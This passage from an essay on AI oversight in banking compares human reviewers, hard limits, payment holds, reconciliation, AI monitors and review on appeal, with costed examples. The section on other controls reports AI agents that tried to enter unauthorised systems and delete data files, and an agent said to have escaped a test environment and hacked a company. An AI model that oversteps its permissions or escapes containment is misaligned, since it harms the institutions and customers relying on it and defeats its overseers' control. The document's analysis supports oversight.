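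Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and 10 true ones, and each reviewer independently confirms 20% of the false matches and 90% of the true ones. A single reviewer would confirm 20 false matches and nine true ones. If two reviewers had to agree, they would confirm four false matches and about eight true ones. The rule makes sense if wrongly stopping someone is worse than missing a match. It works less well if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer. The Act's preamble accepts that a system log of the separate confirmations could be enough, but the second reviewer could log a confirmation without looking at the faces.

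California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, as Cigna's doctors did on average, could hardly do that analysis.

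A business with enough human involvement avoids these rules, so it has a reason to describe a token review as a real one. Much of the customer data that banks hold falls under a federal law instead, so banks may find the definition more useful as a model than as a legal requirement.

European data protection law has a similar boundary, because it restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't be sure of escaping the law by having an employee approve whatever decision the score implies.

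### The dispute over checking individual outputs

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article from May 2026, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human approval of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process instead, as the institutions would have done before they used AI.

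A lot of evidence supports this view. Many errors start with decisions that a reviewer doesn't control, such as which documents the system reads. Reviewers also miss a great deal, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed.

Agents make the problem harder because they can cause damage long before they produce anything for a person to approve. If an agent takes 200 steps to prepare a payment and deletes a file at step 40, reviewing the payment won't restore the file. Reuters reported in June that the Board's draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly.

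One reason to require a named, competent approver is that some errors are specific to a single case. Suppose a borrower phones her loan officer to say that her factory has burned down. The AI's credit proposal accurately reflects the file, and the system works as its designers intended, but the loan is now a bad idea. The loan officer can stop it, while a manager who looks at monthly error rates may not learn about the problem until the borrower stops paying.

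Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* argues that institutions should verify outputs or actions before relying on them for anything important. A system can perform well on average and still be wrong about the payment an approver is reviewing. Naming the approver also gives her a reason to check it, as the prospect of individual feedback did in the Berlin experiments.

The industry's position is closer to the officials'. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the Board to avoid implying that every use of AI needs human oversight. For lower-risk uses and internal tools, it suggests that automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work better than manual steps that add no value. GFMA's members would save money on reviewers, but the argument is sound for something like a $50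 email. It does not justify removing the approver from a large payment.

GFMA also wants accountability to stay with the firm. The Financial Stability Board's draft goes further, holding both institutions and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

In practice, the two approaches compete for money. Suppose a bank produces 10,000 covenant summaries a year and, as in the earlier example, 2% contain an error, each error costs $20,000, and each review costs $60. Without controls, errors would cost $4 million a year. If reviewers catch 35% of the errors, reviewing every summary costs $600,000 and prevents $1.4 million in losses.

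Now suppose an engineer can halve the error rate for $100,000. This prevents $2 million in losses, and reviewing the improved summaries prevents another $700,000. Both are worth paying for, but the engineer is much better value. If the engineer got the error rate below about 0.86%, reviewing every summary would cost more than it saved.

The bank can't make this calculation for payments so large and rare that it has almost no record of errors. An approver is easier to justify for these payments, provided she compares each one with the original instruction. The Board's final guidance also asks for human approval in risky cases, months after one of its executives criticised routine checking. Gupta, who responded to the draft as an individual, would treat risk assessment, performance monitoring and human oversight as a single feedback loop. In the covenant example, the engineer would use the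 errors reviewers find to decide what to fix, and the bank would use the new error rate to decide how many reviewers to keep.

### Errors that other controls catch

A hard limit is a restriction that software enforces whatever the agent tries to do. Suppose an agent can pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $50,000 a day in total. The software will block a payment to an invented account even if it is the thousandth payment that day, when a tired reviewer might miss it. It also caps the daily loss from many small wrong payments. But it would allow a $40,000 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, which a reviewer who looks for the delivery note would catch.

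Limits can also cover actions that reviewers never see. DIGIT describes a case study from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Someone who reads only the agent's finished work might never learn of these attempts. But an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them unless it gets around the restriction. Agents can sometimes get around restrictions. The Express Tribune mentions an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank should therefore test the limits it sets on agents and have someone investigate any attempt to exceed them.

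Making an action reversible reduces the loss from an error, but not the chance of one. For example, a bank could hold each payment for a day and cancel it if someone finds a mistake. Suppose customers and reconciliation reveal 60% of errors within that day. For the earlier $1 million payment, with a 0.1% chance of error, the hold saves an average of $600. Delaying the money by a day costs the recipient about $137 in interest at 5% a year, so the net benefit is $463, compared with $550 for a $150 review that catches 70% of errors.

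A smaller payment costs less to delay but just as much to review, so on these figures the hold is better than the review for payments below about $633,000. A hold can catch errors that only the customer would recognise, such as a payment she never requested, but it catches nothing if nobody looks during the day. It also doesn't help with actions the bank can't undo, such as emailing one customer's records to another, so those need a check beforehand.

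Automated reconciliation treats every payment the same way, so it isn't subject to fatigue or the low-prevalence effect. It would probably have caught Citibank's Revlon payment if it had run before the money left. But reconciliation fails when the payment and the ledger entry contain the same mistake. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice for $18,400 as $81,400 and uses the wrong figure in both. The two records agree, but a reviewer with the invoice could see the error. To catch it automatically, the bank has to compare the payment with something the agent didn't write, such as the original purchase order.

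A second AI can monitor far more of an agent's work than a person can read. The Board suggests recording which tools and data an agent uses and watching for signs of misuse, such as an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires. Someone who approves only the finished output would miss this. However, Devin warns that an AI monitor may repeat the failures of the AI it watches, and wants institutions to test these monitors and keep enough evidence to reconstruct what they did. A monitor that sees only the same file as the agent can't object to the loan because of the borrower's fire, as a person who knows about the fire can.

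Monitoring also creates work for people. If agents take 50,000 correct actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff receive 500 false alarms. At five minutes each, these take about 42 hours a day to check, which is full-time work for five or six people. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about four hours. The AI judges that screen drafts before human review can create the same problem if the organisation sends the drafts they reject to people instead of back to the AI.

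### Human review only on appeal

Reviewing decisions only on appeal uses reviewers' time efficiently because people affected by an error often know something that isn't in the file. An applicant may see at once that the bank has the wrong income for her, while a reviewer with the same wrong figure has no reason to doubt it.

Suppose an AI system refuses 2,000 loan applications, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others appeal, the bank receives 110 appeals. The table compares reviewing these appeals with reviewing all 2,000 refusals in advance. It assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors on appeal, with the applicant's help, and 40% in advance.

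| | Review on appeal | Review of every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 110 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 16 | 80 |
| Reviews per correction | 7 | 25 |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 184 | 120 |

Each review on appeal achieves far more, but most wrongly refused applicants never appeal. The bank can reach some of them by tracing the error behind each successful appeal. If the 16 corrections all involve a type of payslip that the AI misreads, and that misreading caused 100 of the wrong refusals, rechecking everyone with such a payslip would help another 84 people.

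A person reviewing an appeal is also primed, because they normally know that the bank has already refused the application. It would be better to have someone else judge the application from the documents and the applicant's explanation before seeing the AI's decision. European data protection law gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision in many cases where the decision was fully automated. These rights are of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that the bank used AI or why it refused her.

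### Blame for a bad approval

When a reviewer approves a bad output, her name is on the record, so she is the easiest person to blame. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can work. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

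Vasquez was at fault, but she didn't decide how much depended on her attention. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the safety staff in each car from two to one. It also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber supervised its safety drivers poorly and did too little to counter the inattention that develops when people rely on automation.

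Blaming a reviewer for mistakes doesn't give her more time to review. If she has four minutes for a file that takes twenty to read, she can't read it all, even under threat of dismissal. She may send back anything that looks unusual, which protects her but raises false alarms. If her manager also punishes delays, she may approve whatever would be easiest to defend later, which is often the AI's recommendation.

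Suppose a reviewer at a bank expects three times as much blame for overruling a correct AI recommendation as for following a wrong one. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule the AI only when she thinks it has more than a 75% chance of being wrong. If she thinks the chance is 60%, she will approve work she believes is probably wrong. An employer can make this worse by requiring a written explanation for every override but not for approvals. Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting near misses, which the bank needs to know about to fix the process.

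Making managers accountable for the process puts responsibility on the people who can change it. British banks must already document what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can penalise managers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their area. In 2023 a UK regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed its supplier during an IT migration that failed in 2018. Under a similar approach to AI review, a manager who sets a quota of 120 files a day would have to justify it.

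The reviewer should still answer for carelessness when she had the time, information and authority to do the job. Devin asks institutions that rely on human review to preserve the basis for it. For a covenant summary, the bank could record which documents the reviewer opened, what she checked and how many other files were waiting. The bank could then tell whether she missed an amendment despite having access to it and time to read it, or whether the software never gave her access to the folder.
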